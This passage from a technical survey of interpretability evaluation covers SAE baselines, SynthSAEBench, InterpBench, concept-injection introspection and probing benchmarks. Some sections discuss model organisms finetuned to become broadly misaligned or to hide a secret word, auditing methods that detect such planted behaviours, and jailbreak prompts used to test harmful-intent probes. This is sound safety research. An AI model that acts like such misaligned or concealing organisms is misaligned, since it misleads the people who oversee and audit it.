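| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The baselines are also less random than their names suggest. The probing and interpretability scores depend only on when each latent is active, which the encoder determines, and both frozen-decoder baselines have a fully trained encoder. Only the frozen-encoder baseline tests whether random activation patterns can score well. It lost 38% of the above-chance probing accuracy, and only about 30% of its latents had interpretability scores above 0.7. Random patterns still do surprisingly well. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary, since some of the 73,728 latents will correlate with any given concept by chance.

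The soft-frozen decoder can still learn a lot about the model's features. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that it can't learn them, because they calculate that any random starting direction has practically no chance of having a cosine of 0.8 with a given feature. But a direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point while reaching a cosine of 0.6 with almost any feature, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Chance cosines in 2,304 dimensions are around 0.02, so a cosine of 0.6 means that the SAE has learned a lot about the feature. Raising the limit to 0.95, which still allows a cosine of 0.31 with a feature, lowered the editing score only from 0.73 to 0.68. Freezing the directions completely lowered it to 0.56, so a small amount of learning made a large difference to the score.

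The researchers repeated the comparison on a later layer of Gemma and on Llama-3-8B. Editing scores were almost the same for trained SAEs (0.51–0.53) and baselines (0.48–0.52), but this is not good evidence that the baselines work, because an edit that changes nothing preserves all the other facts and so scores about 0.5. One Llama baseline failed completely, with zero explained variance and 50% probing accuracy, but still scored 0.485 on editing. Even the trained SAEs could barely edit the models in these two settings.

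Across both models and all three layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three seeds per SAE, the remaining comparisons don't show that the baselines are equally good. It is therefore too strong to say that the baselines match trained SAEs, but the study shows that an SAE can get respectable benchmark scores with much less learning than most readers would assume. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the evaluation methods rather than of SAEs. They recommend that anyone proposing a new design train the same three baselines and report the gap on each measure.

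One objection is that SAEs may represent a concept with a group of latents, so testing latents one at a time would underrate the SAEs. To address this, the researchers also tried probes on the five most informative latents. The gap between the trained SAE and the best baseline was 3.0% to 7.9%, which they consider too small to vindicate the trained SAEs. On Gemma's layer 12, BatchTopK scored 0.85 and its best baseline scored 0.80.

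TopK had recovered almost every planted direction in the synthetic data, but on Gemma, partly random versions of it again scored close to the trained version. Korznikov and colleagues infer that TopK's advantage is an artifact of the simplified synthetic data and does not transfer to real activations. This doesn't follow, because if the benchmarks can't show whether an SAE has recovered a model's features, as they argue, then TopK could have recovered them and still scored close to the partly random versions.

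### SynthSAEBench

The features in that synthetic test were independent, but features in real text are not. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench to include more of the structure that causes trouble for SAEs in language models. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and generates each vector as follows:

1. Draw a random number for each feature from a normal distribution with weak correlations between features. A feature is a candidate for activation if its number exceeds a threshold, which is set so that the feature has the intended frequency. The frequencies range from 40% to 0.05%.
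2. Apply a hierarchy. Of the features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees, in which each feature has up to four children. A child can be active only when its parent is, as "golden retriever" requires "dog". At most one child of the same parent can be active at a time.
3. Draw the strength of each active feature, with an average between 4 and 5. A child is stronger when its parent is stronger.
4. Multiply each strength by the feature's direction, add up the results, and add a constant vector.

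On average, 34 features are active at a time. The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents. Training one on 200 million vectors takes 15–20 minutes on a single H100 graphics processor.

Besides explained variance, the benchmark has two main scores, both of which require known features. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs latents one to one with planted features to maximize total similarity, then averages the cosines of the pairs. F1 measures whether a latent is active when its feature is. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the latent's activations that coincide with the feature) and recall (the share of the feature's activations during which the latent is also active).

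Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE designs at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five seeds per setting. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 but reconstructed the vectors poorly. Matching pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but poor MCC and F1. BatchTopK and JumpReLU performed similarly. The best SAE reached an F1 of only about 0.88, while logistic regression probes trained on the true labels averaged 0.974, so the information was linearly accessible. Raising L0 improved recall and lowered precision in every design.

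Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also reduced the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256 while keeping the same features, which makes the features' directions overlap more. Most designs then reconstructed the vectors less well. Matching pursuit reconstructed them better, but its MCC and F1 fell. Nobody could have measured this combination in a language model. They conclude that matching pursuit's more flexible encoder exploits chance overlaps between directions to reduce the error without finding the features. They suggest that this may be why simple linear encoders are so hard to beat.

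### Results that change between synthetic set-ups

We can check whether a synthetic result holds in another synthetic experiment before checking whether it holds in a language model. Korznikov and colleagues also trained their four designs on SynthSAEBench. They scored recovery by the mean maximum cosine similarity between planted and learned directions, a measure that doesn't require pairing the directions one-to-one.

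| Design | Explained variance, *k* = 20 | Recovery, *k* = 20 | Recovery, *k* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| JumpReLU | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| BatchTopK | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Matryoshka | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.38 |

Matryoshka SAEs came last in this test, although they had ranked ahead of BatchTopK and JumpReLU, in first place, in the benchmark's own paper. Korznikov and colleagues report that the results confirm their findings and don't comment on the conflict.

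Both groups used the same generator, so it can't explain the reversal, but their training and scoring differed. Korznikov and colleagues kept the hyperparameters from their own synthetic study, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tuned JumpReLU for synthetic data and gave Matryoshka SAEs an extra loss that revives inactive latents at each level. They found that this loss helps, especially when L0 is low. Until someone trains both versions and scores them the same way, we can only say that Matryoshka ranks first under one training recipe. The TopK result is also unconfirmed, since Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test plain TopK.

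In the table, TopK also has the best recovery on SynthSAEBench, whose data includes correlations and hierarchy. This is evidence against the suggestion that TopK leads only because of simplified data.

The generators differ greatly in difficulty. One measure of superposition is the average cosine between each feature and its closest neighbour. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put it at 0.15 for SynthSAEBench, while the same formula gives about 0.36 for 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions.

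The difference matters for a linear encoder. With 20 features active in 100 dimensions, the interference in any other feature's reading has a standard deviation of √(20/100) = 0.45 times the typical strength of an active feature. About 40 of the 3,180 inactive features will then read higher than a typical active one by chance. In SynthSAEBench the standard deviation is about √(34/768) = 0.21 times the typical strength, so this almost never happens. An SAE that fails to identify which of the 3,200 features are active might therefore do much better on SynthSAEBench. TopK's 99.9% shows that the directions can still be found under heavy interference.

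Making synthetic data more realistic can help one sparse autoencoder design and harm another. When Korznikov and colleagues gave the features realistic frequencies, TopK's recovery fell from 99.9% to 43%, but BatchTopK's rose from 0.1% to between 7% and 9%, presumably because common features are easier to learn. These results contradict their argument that because three designs fail on the simple version, more realistic data would only be harder.

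Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested how sensitive their rankings are to the generator by varying the correlations, frequencies, hierarchy depth and spread of strengths. In almost every setting, Matryoshka SAEs had the best latent quality and matching pursuit had the best reconstruction. The main exception, described in the previous section, occurs when strengths vary a lot.

The finding that correlations have little effect applies only to weak correlations, apart from those that the hierarchy creates. By the paper's formulas, the correlation between the normal numbers of two typical features is only about 0.05 at the standard setting. At stronger settings, the software rescales the correlations to keep the distribution valid, and a typical pair never gets much beyond 0.08. In language, many features that look unrelated probably occur together much more often than this, and the SAE loss can reward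 merging them.

### Reproducing known patterns and predicting new ones

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso list five patterns that researchers had already seen in language-model SAEs and that also occur in SynthSAEBench. They conclude that "performance on SynthSAEBench transfers to results on real LLM SAEs". The patterns differ in how much they support this conclusion.

Two of these patterns would probably appear in almost any synthetic data. A higher L0 makes latents active more often, and any detector that reports more positives tends to gain recall and lose precision. A probe trained on the correct labels for a feature should also detect it better than a latent trained without labels. Finding these two patterns in SynthSAEBench is therefore weak evidence that it resembles a language model.

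The results for Matryoshka and matching pursuit are more informative, because a synthetic data generator could easily have produced the opposite results. *Learning Multilevel Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) had reported better probing and concept erasure in a language model, but slightly worse reconstruction. In an earlier experiment on language models, matching pursuit had reconstructed well but scored poorly on SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests. SynthSAEBench reproduces both patterns, at least with its creators' training recipes. The fifth pattern, the near-tie between BatchTopK and JumpReLU, is weaker evidence because the researchers tuned JumpReLU for the synthetic data.

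All five patterns were known before the benchmark existed, and its creators deliberately included the hierarchy and correlations known to cause problems for SAEs. That is a sensible way to build a model, and a good generator should reproduce the patterns, but many different generators could reproduce all five and differ on a sixth. Of the four premises in the previous section, the agreement supports resemblance. Transfer of rankings requires that a design that does better on the synthetic data also does better in a language model, including designs nobody has tried there yet.

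A stronger test would be to predict the rankings in advance. Researchers could score several new designs on SynthSAEBench, publish the ranking, and then train the same designs on a language model to see whether it holds. With five designs, a random guess has a 1 in 120 chance of getting the whole ranking right.

The closest thing to such a test is a follow-up by one of the benchmark's creators. In *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, Chanin (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, to improve SAE scores on SynthSAEBench by running its own experiments. Within about two days, with occasional suggestions from Chanin, it raised F1 from 0.88 to 0.97, matching the logistic regression probes, and MCC from 0.78 to 0.84. Chanin estimates that even a perfect encoder would reach an MCC of about 0.87, because the SAE has far fewer latents than there are features.

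One of the improvements came from a 2010 dictionary-learning paper. The encoder makes a first estimate of the latents, then corrects them using what the reconstruction missed, rather than computing them in one pass. With more than three rounds of correction, the SAE, much like matching pursuit, explained more variance but tracked the planted features less well.

These gains have not yet carried over to language models. Chanin reports that the new encoder "seems to break" there at the step size that worked on the synthetic data. With smaller steps, any improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. He thinks some of the other changes will almost certainly help but has not shown that they do. One reader's team of Claude agents had reached an F1 of 0.989 with a different method, but the reader had not tested it on language models either.

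Some of the gain may be specific to the one synthetic model Claude used, since Claude tried many ideas against it and kept the ones that raised the score. This result therefore doesn't show that synthetic gains in general don't transfer. Chanin also suspects that the gain is partly specific to that model, and plans a set of synthetic models with varied properties so that a change has to work on all of them. This would filter out improvements that exploit one generator, but it wouldn't show whether any of the generators resembles a language model closely enough for gains to transfer.

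The other obstacle is measurement on real models. When Chanin tested changes with SAEBench, one score sometimes rose while another fell. His later audit, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, recommends against using either score at its standard settings. Because the audit relies partly on planted features, agreement between the remaining scores and SynthSAEBench is not fully independent evidence that synthetic results carry over to real models.

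Chanin estimates that properly evaluating one change on language models can easily cost more than $1,000 in computing, because it takes several seeds and several values of L0. That is a lot for an independent researcher, but a large laboratory could rank five new designs on synthetic data and then check the ranking on language models at little expense. Doing so would give much better evidence about whether synthetic results carry over than reproducing another known pattern on synthetic data.

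## Signals planted in trained language models

Some researchers train a real network to contain a circuit, belief or habit they chose, so that they have a known answer in a more realistic setting. However, this training can leave traces that a behaviour learned naturally would not, and an interpretability method may be detecting those traces.

### Building a known circuit into a transformer

A circuit is the set of components and connections in a network that carries out a task. Tracr, a tool that translates short programs directly into transformer weights, produces networks with exactly known circuits. But most of their weights and activations are zero and none of their features are in superposition, so they are poor stand-ins for networks trained in the usual way. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, tried to fix this with 86 small transformers that learned their circuits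 by gradient descent. They took 85 of the circuits from Tracr programs and the last from a simplified account of how GPT-2 handles sentences in which John gives something to Mary.

Interchange intervention training (IIT) starts from a high-level model, a program written as a graph of steps, and a map that assigns each step to a component of the transformer. Suppose the program computes *a* + *b* and then adds *c*, and the map assigns *a* + *b* to one attention head. For the input (2, 3, 4), the program returns 9. If we patch in the value of *a* + *b* from a run on (10, 1, 7), it returns 11 + 4 = 15. IIT patches the head's output in the same way and penalises any answer other than 15. After training on many such pairs, the head has to carry *a* + *b*, and later components have to read it from there.

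IIT never patches the components that the map leaves out. Suppose one unmapped head adds *a* to the output and another subtracts it. They cancel in every run that IIT checks, so the network passes perfectly. But patching only the head that adds *a* changes the output from 9 to 17. A circuit-finding method would lose points for correctly reporting this head.

Strict IIT (SIIT) also patches components outside the circuit, one at a time, and penalises any change in the output. Gupta and colleagues trained their 16 main models until they passed both kinds of patching test on all the validation data. Patching components outside the circuit often changed the output of models trained with plain IIT, but rarely changed the output of the SIIT models.

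The resulting ground truth is good but not perfect. Replacing the output of a component outside the circuit with its average had no effect, as intended, but replacing it with zero sometimes did. This is because SIIT allows such components to add a constant to the output. Patching from another input keeps that constant, while zeroing removes it. Gupta and colleagues accept that the circuits may not be entirely correct, but note that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable.

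Evan Anders suspected that because SIIT patches one unused component at a time, two unused heads could learn to compensate for each other. In *Crafting polysemantic transformer benchmarks with known circuits* (2024), Anders therefore patched a random subset of the unused components at each step, including each with 50% probability. Anders also trained several circuits into one model so that they shared an MLP, hoping to get neurons that respond to unrelated things, as in language models, but did not have time to check whether this happened.

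### What InterpBench found about circuit discovery

Gupta and colleagues used the 16 models to compare methods that search for circuits automatically. ACDC patches connections and discards those that make little difference. Subnetwork probing uses gradients to learn which components it can switch off. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection, and a variant called EAP with integrated gradients averages the gradients over several points. They scored each method by AUROC, which here is the chance that the method ranks a random connection in the circuit above a random one outside it.

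Earlier tests on circuits mostly worked out by hand found no clear difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing. On InterpBench, ACDC was clearly better (*p* ≈ 0.0004). Plain EAP did badly, but EAP with integrated gradients was not significantly different from ACDC. Gupta and colleagues conclude that it is as good as ACDC on these tasks, which is too strong, since 16 models may be too few to detect a real difference.

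The ranking may also depend on how the circuits were planted. The SIIT models had very small gradients, possibly because training continued until they scored 100%. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the small gradients could explain why subnetwork probing and plain EAP did poorly. If so, these methods might do better on a normally trained network. In other respects, the SIIT models were more like normally trained networks than Tracr's models were. Their weights had a similar distribution to those of normally trained networks, and removing the components that ACDC rejected affected their accuracy more as it does in those networks.

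Gupta and colleagues call InterpBench a worst-case analysis, arguing that a method that fails on such small models won't give faithful results on the largest ones. This argument, like the same one for SynthSAEBench, holds only if the test is easier in every respect that matters to the method. Having only one circuit per model makes InterpBench easier, but small gradients make it harder for methods that rely on gradients.

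This is also why researchers can't simply optimise a method for a high InterpBench score, as developers do with exam benchmarks. They don't know which algorithm a realistically trained model learned, and forcing a model to learn a chosen algorithm raises the question of whether the algorithm and the training are realistic. A method tuned on InterpBench could improve its score by adapting to peculiarities of SIIT. One of the benchmark's creators has defended the approach, arguing that a known circuit replaces many separate sources of doubt with the single problem of making the model realistic enough, and thinks better versions could still drive progress. That seems right as a research programme, but until someone solves that problem, a high score can't replace the other checks on a method.

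### Narrow finetuning leaves readable traces

Researchers can plant a behaviour in a much larger model by finetuning it, which means training it further on a small dataset. They call the result a model organism. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) examines 33 model organisms built from seven language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty learned false facts, for example about baking cakes, from invented documents. Six were trained on bad advice, such as reckless financial tips, and became misaligned more generally. Another six hid a secret word in a game, and one developed a preference for cats after training only on number sequences.

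The method needs no text about the planted topic. Minder and colleagues ran the original and the finetuned model on 10,000 samples of ordinary text and subtracted one model's hidden states from the other's at the middle layer. They averaged these differences at each of the first five token positions, then converted the averages into the words they most resemble. At the best position, 20% to 80% of these words were relevant to the finetuning data. They also used the averages to steer the finetuned model. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered cat-loving model offered "a cozy cat coffee for the cat loving".

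To measure how much this reveals, they gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, and asked it to work out what the finetuning had been for. Other agents could only send prompts to the two models and read the answers. A second language model, which had been given the correct answer, graded each agent's description from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 required roughly the right topic, and higher grades required specific details.

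| Agent | Prompts allowed | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Prompting only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

Minder and colleagues summarise the last column as a more than 30-fold improvement in identifying specific details. The improvement is real, but the ratio is imprecise because the 1% probably represents only one or two successes. One organism out of 33 would already be 3%, so the 1% presumably counts individual runs, and five runs per organism would make 165 in total.

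### Why planted behaviours may be easier to find

Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a constant push towards cakes lowers the loss on all of them, and the model has no examples from which to learn when to leave it out. To test this, they replaced the part of the finetuned model's states along the average difference with the original model's value. Predictions on the finetuning data got worse in all three models. On ordinary text, predictions improved in two of the three, as expected if the push is harmful there. In the third, Gemma 3 1B, replacing the part along almost any direction did some damage, so the result is unclear.

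As a control for this test, they used differences between pairs of the original model's own states. This control is stricter than a random direction, which the later layers might ignore, because the model is likely to use the directions in which its states vary. Replacing the part of a state along these directions had little effect, except in Gemma.

A natural behaviour usually comes from varied training data with no single topic, so there is less reason to expect a constant shift in activations. Models with ordinary chat training showed little or no trace. Minder and colleagues also compared narrowly finetuned chat models with their base models, so the difference included everything that chat training had changed. The agent did about as well as before, which suggests that a little narrow training can obscure the effects of much broader training.

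This helps explain why tools that uncovered planted quirks in earlier studies did not help Karvonen and colleagues predict natural behaviours. A tool could find all 33 planted behaviours by reading an average shift, even if it could not find a behaviour that appears only in certain situations. Success on such models still matters to an auditor who has the original model and wants to know whether someone has narrowly finetuned it.

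Mixing unrelated text into the training data makes the planted behaviour harder to find. Minder and colleagues added between 4,000 and 80,000 samples of web text to a fixed set of 40,000 finetuning documents. Even the smallest amount clearly weakened the traces. With equal amounts of web text and finetuning documents, the agents' average grade was never above 2. But in Qwen3 1.7B, some relevant words remained readable at every ratio.

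Mixing can also weaken the planted behaviour. In Llama 3.2 1B, adding only 4,000 samples reduced the traces to the baseline, but the model also learned the false facts less firmly. The behaviour could therefore be harder to find just because it is weaker. The other two models showed much less of this trade-off. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the planted behaviour, but they can't rule out that other artefacts remain. A study that uses such a model should therefore report the mixing ratio and a measurement of how strongly the model shows the behaviour.

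### Planted controls before a null result

Planted controls can also support a null result in a real model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, by Nadaf, investigates why narrow training on bad advice makes a model misaligned more broadly. One hypothesis is that the model's weights can move in a "persona" direction, towards a more reckless speaker, with almost no effect on its ordinary predictions. Training could then easily move the weights in that direction.

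Nadaf tested this on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by moving the weights a distance ε in the persona directions and measuring the divergence between the new predictions and the old ones. For small steps,

divergence ≈ *c* · ε^β

An ordinary direction has β = 2, so doubling the step multiplies the divergence by 4. An unusually flat direction has a larger β. With β = 4, for example, doubling the step multiplies the divergence by 16.

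The measured exponent was 2.001, a null result for the flat direction. This alone would be weak evidence, since a faulty procedure might return 2 for everything. Nadaf therefore required the procedure to pass three tests before any persona result counted. It had to return about 2 for a planted curve with β = 2, above 3 for a planted curve with β = 4, and between 1.6 and 2.4 for random weight directions. It returned 2.00, 4.00 and 2.002, respectively.

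According to the more detailed account, a formula generated both planted curves, so the planted controls tested only the step that fits an exponent to the data. One appendix instead describes these controls as inserting a signal into the real model. The random directions went through the whole procedure, but the correct answer for them was 2. A bug that moved the wrong weights could also give 2 for every direction, and none of the controls would reveal it.

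A better test would be to plant a flat direction in the model itself. The experimenter could add the product of two new matrices, *B* and *A*, to one weight matrix, with both *B* and *A* starting at zero. Moving each by ε in a fixed direction changes the weights in proportion to ε², and the divergence grows with the square of that change, so the whole procedure should return β = 4.

Another null result in the same study has a control that did involve the model. Nadaf tried to remove the broad misalignment while sparing the model's ability to portray a bad adviser, and found no sign that the two could be separated. To check that the test could detect an effect, Nadaf also removed a direction that should have one. This lowered the model's preference for misaligned answers by 0.409 on the study's scale, compared with 0.122 for a random direction. The test could therefore detect an effect, but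 by Nadaf's calculation it could have missed one large enough to matter.

### When the injection writes the answer

Concept injection is a harder case because the measuring instrument is the model's own report. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey added a vector for a concept, such as bread, to a model's hidden states, then asked whether the model detected an injected "thought" and what the thought was about. The experimenter knows exactly what the signal is and when it was present. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never claimed to detect one.

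Injecting a vector for bread into a model makes it more likely to talk about bread. If the model then answers "yes, it's about bread," it may have detected the injection, or the injection may only have made the word more likely to appear in its answer.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, measured detection of an injection separately from naming the concept. They repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B-A22B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, 4% to 54% of Qwen's coherent answers reported an injection, but only 1% to 14% named the right concept. There were no false alarms in 30 trials without an injection. By the rule of thumb given earlier, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 10%.

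When Qwen named a wrong concept, it chose "apple" 74.8% of the time. If the model had partly identified the injected concept, we would expect its mistakes to be related to it. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer, while right ones came after about 43 words on average with injection at layer 35. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without identifying it, and that they name the right concept only when steering overcomes the default guess.

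To test this more directly, they stopped the injection at the end of the question, before Qwen began to answer. Detection barely changed. Naming fell sharply when they injected at layers 50 to 90, as their explanation predicts, but it did not fall significantly at layers 20 to 40, which include the layers they consider best for studying detection (20 to 35). The result doesn't show that the model recognised the concept at those layers, since the answer can still draw on the altered states of the question.

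*Latent Introspection* (2026), which asks a model about a concept injected into an earlier message, has the same ambiguity. According to Lederman and Mahowald, the stored states retained enough information to pick out the injected concept from a list. They object that this shows only that the effects of steering persist, not that the model recognises them.

Detection seems safer, because a vector for bread has no direct connection to the idea of having received an injection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports an argument that this makes detection the strongest existing test of whether a model's report depends on its internal state. But the injection may make a model more likely to say yes to any question, as it did in *Detecting the Disturbance*. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports the same bias in small open models but adds that larger ones may not have it.

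In the larger models, the bias depends on the question. Lederman and Mahowald found little of it on simple factual questions. But when they asked whether another model had received an injection, at many layers the models said yes as often as when asked about themselves. Even at a layer and strength where these two rates differed, Qwen claimed to feel that it had hands in 29% of coherent answers, and agreed in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At those settings it claimed to detect its own injection more often than it made either of these claims, and that difference is the evidence for real detection. The size of the effect is therefore the rate of claimed detection minus the rate of yes answers to the closest control question.

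A model's answer can also understate what the model detects. In trials where the models denied an injection, their middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times more strongly than they did without an injection, but later layers suppressed this preference. A general bias towards "yes" doesn't explain the increase, because injection had the opposite effect on unrelated questions whose answer was "no".

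A test of whether a model can name an injected concept also needs a matched control. With the same concept injected, the experimenter could show the model a list of words and ask, in separate runs, which word was injected and which word it would like to pick. If the model chooses the injected concept equally often for both questions, its correct answers are not evidence that it identified the injection.

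## What a benchmark claim requires, and how benchmarks go wrong

Suppose the team from the invented example tries amplification on a real language model and reports that the model now gets 73% of BLiMP's sentence pairs right, up from 71%. To support this claim about a task, the team needs:

- A measure of the task's own output, such as BLiMP's score.
- Strong, simple alternatives, such as a reworded prompt, tuned with as much effort as the new method.
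- Test data that played no part in choosing the settings, including some of a different kind. If the team tried 20 strengths of amplification on the test pairs and reported the best, part of the gain is luck.
- An estimate of the error, over test items and, if the method involves training, over random seeds.
- Evidence that the score measures what its name suggests. If the unacceptable sentences in a grammar test were usually longer, a method could raise the score just by making the model prefer short sentences.

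Many interpretability benchmarks are not designed to meet the first requirement. They score some property of the method itself, such as how well an SAE reconstructs hidden states, as a proxy for its usefulness. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, suggest a simple test for whether a task is practical, which is whether someone can describe it without mentioning interpretability. Detecting harmful requests passes this test, but finding the direction that stores a variable does not. Proxies are usually easier to measure, but they indicate usefulness only if methods with better proxy scores also do better on practical tasks.

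### SAE probes and ordinary classifiers

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs help classify text from a model's hidden states. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline appeared on the front page, and used hidden states from Gemma-2-9B. To build an SAE probe, they encoded each state with the SAE, kept the latents whose average activations differed most between the two classes (usually 16 or 128), and fitted a logistic regression to those. If latents correspond to concepts, such a probe should find the right concept even when training data is scarce or unreliable and an ordinary probe would overfit.

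With 113 tasks and many possible SAE probes, some are bound to outperform other methods by chance. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore simulated a practitioner who tries several methods on each task, keeps the one with the best validation score and uses it on the test data. They first gave the practitioner five ordinary methods, ranging from logistic regression to a small neural network, then added SAE probes to see whether test scores improved.

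SAE probes did not improve average performance. With up to 1,024 training examples, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUROC fell slightly. SAE probes also brought no meaningful average improvement with smaller training sets, down to two examples, or when one class made up only 5% of the data. The researchers then tested label noise by flipping up to half of the training labels. Because this corrupts the validation scores too, they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and the SAE probe was no better on average.

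For eight tasks, the test data differed in kind from the training data, and SAE probes often performed worse than logistic regression. In one task, detecting the phrase "living room", a single latent had an AUROC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 on French translations, because it did not respond to the French phrase. Describing the latent as "mentions of living rooms" would hide this limitation.

An earlier study at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAE probes. It let them use the whole text by taking each latent's highest value over all tokens. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of tasks on which SAE probes beat the baseline rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But that baseline used only the last token. Once they added a baseline that also combined information from all tokens, the share fell to 8.7%. More than half of the apparent gain had come from giving one side more to read.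 (The study gives the number of tasks in this comparison as 60, but the percentages match 1, 9 and 4 out of 46. In either case the counts are small.)

The study also found faults in the tasks. In one dataset, the task is to tell whether a person or ChatGPT wrote a text. A latent that responds mainly to punctuation scored 0.82 on it, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts more often ended in a space. In CoLA, an established test of grammatical acceptability, the majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000 sentences. The study found both faults through SAE latents, but an ordinary logistic regression also revealed them.

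One SAE latent was much more accurate than logistic regression on the sentences that CoLA had apparently mislabelled. But all the classifiers had about the same accuracy on the full set of corrected labels, so the latent must have done worse than logistic regression on the sentences that CoLA had labelled correctly.

Kantamneni and colleagues still regard probing as a proxy for usefulness, though a better one than reconstruction error. They say that even a perfect dictionary of a model's features might have only a slight advantage over ordinary probes, and suggest testing this on toy models whose features are known. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a post about the study, they argue that without measurable improvement on a useful task, it is unclear whether the field is making progress.

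### Harmful requests with new jailbreaks

Smith and colleagues ran a similar test in 2025 on a single safety-relevant task, detecting harmful intent in prompts to a chat model. Some prompts included jailbreaks, texts designed to trick a model into complying. Others contained a harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as its word count. The team trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on another 3,850 from different sources, with kinds of jailbreaks and innocent requests that were not in the training set. They expected SAE probes to generalize better to such data, because a probe that uses only a few meaningful latents is less likely to rely on accidental correlations.

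An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on new kinds of prompt. Probes on a single SAE latent could not even fit the training data. Probes on about 20 latents were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

To check whether the SAE itself was losing information, the team trained linear probes on its reconstructions of the hidden states. Compared with probes on the original states, their AUROC was 0.002 lower on held-out prompts of the familiar kind and 0.048 lower on the new ones. Testing only on familiar prompts would have missed almost all of the loss.

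The linear probe was almost perfect, so the experiment could show that SAE probes were worse but not that they were noticeably better. It was still informative, because the team would have counted a different method that came close to the baseline as a success. The SAEs had also helped the baseline. While inspecting SAE latents, the team noticed that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, and it removed this and similar misleading differences before the final comparison. Otherwise, the linear probe might have learned them and done worse on new prompts.

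The team gave SAE research a lower priority, citing this result and negative results from other groups. It did not conclude that SAEs are useless, and in hindsight it was unsure whether even an ideal SAE should win, because "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. The winning probe also reads hidden states, so the result does not count against interpretability in general. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, reports that simple steering, another internal method, was more effective than more complex methods in Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet realises that it is being tested.

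### Steering a model towards a concept

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares methods for detecting a concept in a text and for steering a model to write about it. It tests them on two layers in each of two sizes of Gemma 2, using 500 concepts per layer taken from published descriptions of SAE latents. A language model wrote passages that express each concept, and a method's detection score is its AUROC for distinguishing these from passages that don't express the concept.

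For steering, Gemma answers ordinary instructions while the method tries to bring in the concept. A second language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the ratings:

3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and any rating of 0 makes the whole score 0. The researchers chose the steering strength for each concept on five instructions and scored the method on five others. The table shows averages over models and layers.

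| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (finetuning a small set of added weights) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
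| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

The linear probe was among the best detectors but one of the worst steering methods, another sign that a direction that is good for detecting a concept can be poor for inducing it. Choosing latents with labelled examples greatly improved SAEs' detection but not their steering.

Wu and colleagues included a classifier that only counts words because texts written by a language model tend to have statistical giveaways. It reached 0.914 in detection, so much of the detection score may reflect typical vocabulary. In the steering test, a latent with a wrong published description brings in the wrong concept and gets a zero from the judge, however strongly it controls the model. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor descriptions explain at least part of the SAEs' low scores.

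Jørgensen and Hansen followed this up in *Steering LLMs?* (May 2026). They looked for latents that are active in Stack Exchange posts with a particular tag, such as "baseball", and rarely active in other posts, instead of using the published descriptions. They kept the 50 best matches for each of several forums. On Gemma-2-9B, latents matched on several of the forums steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though still less well than prompting. They also tested 100 random latents with their published descriptions and got scores close to the original ones, so the improvement doesn't come from a more generous evaluation.

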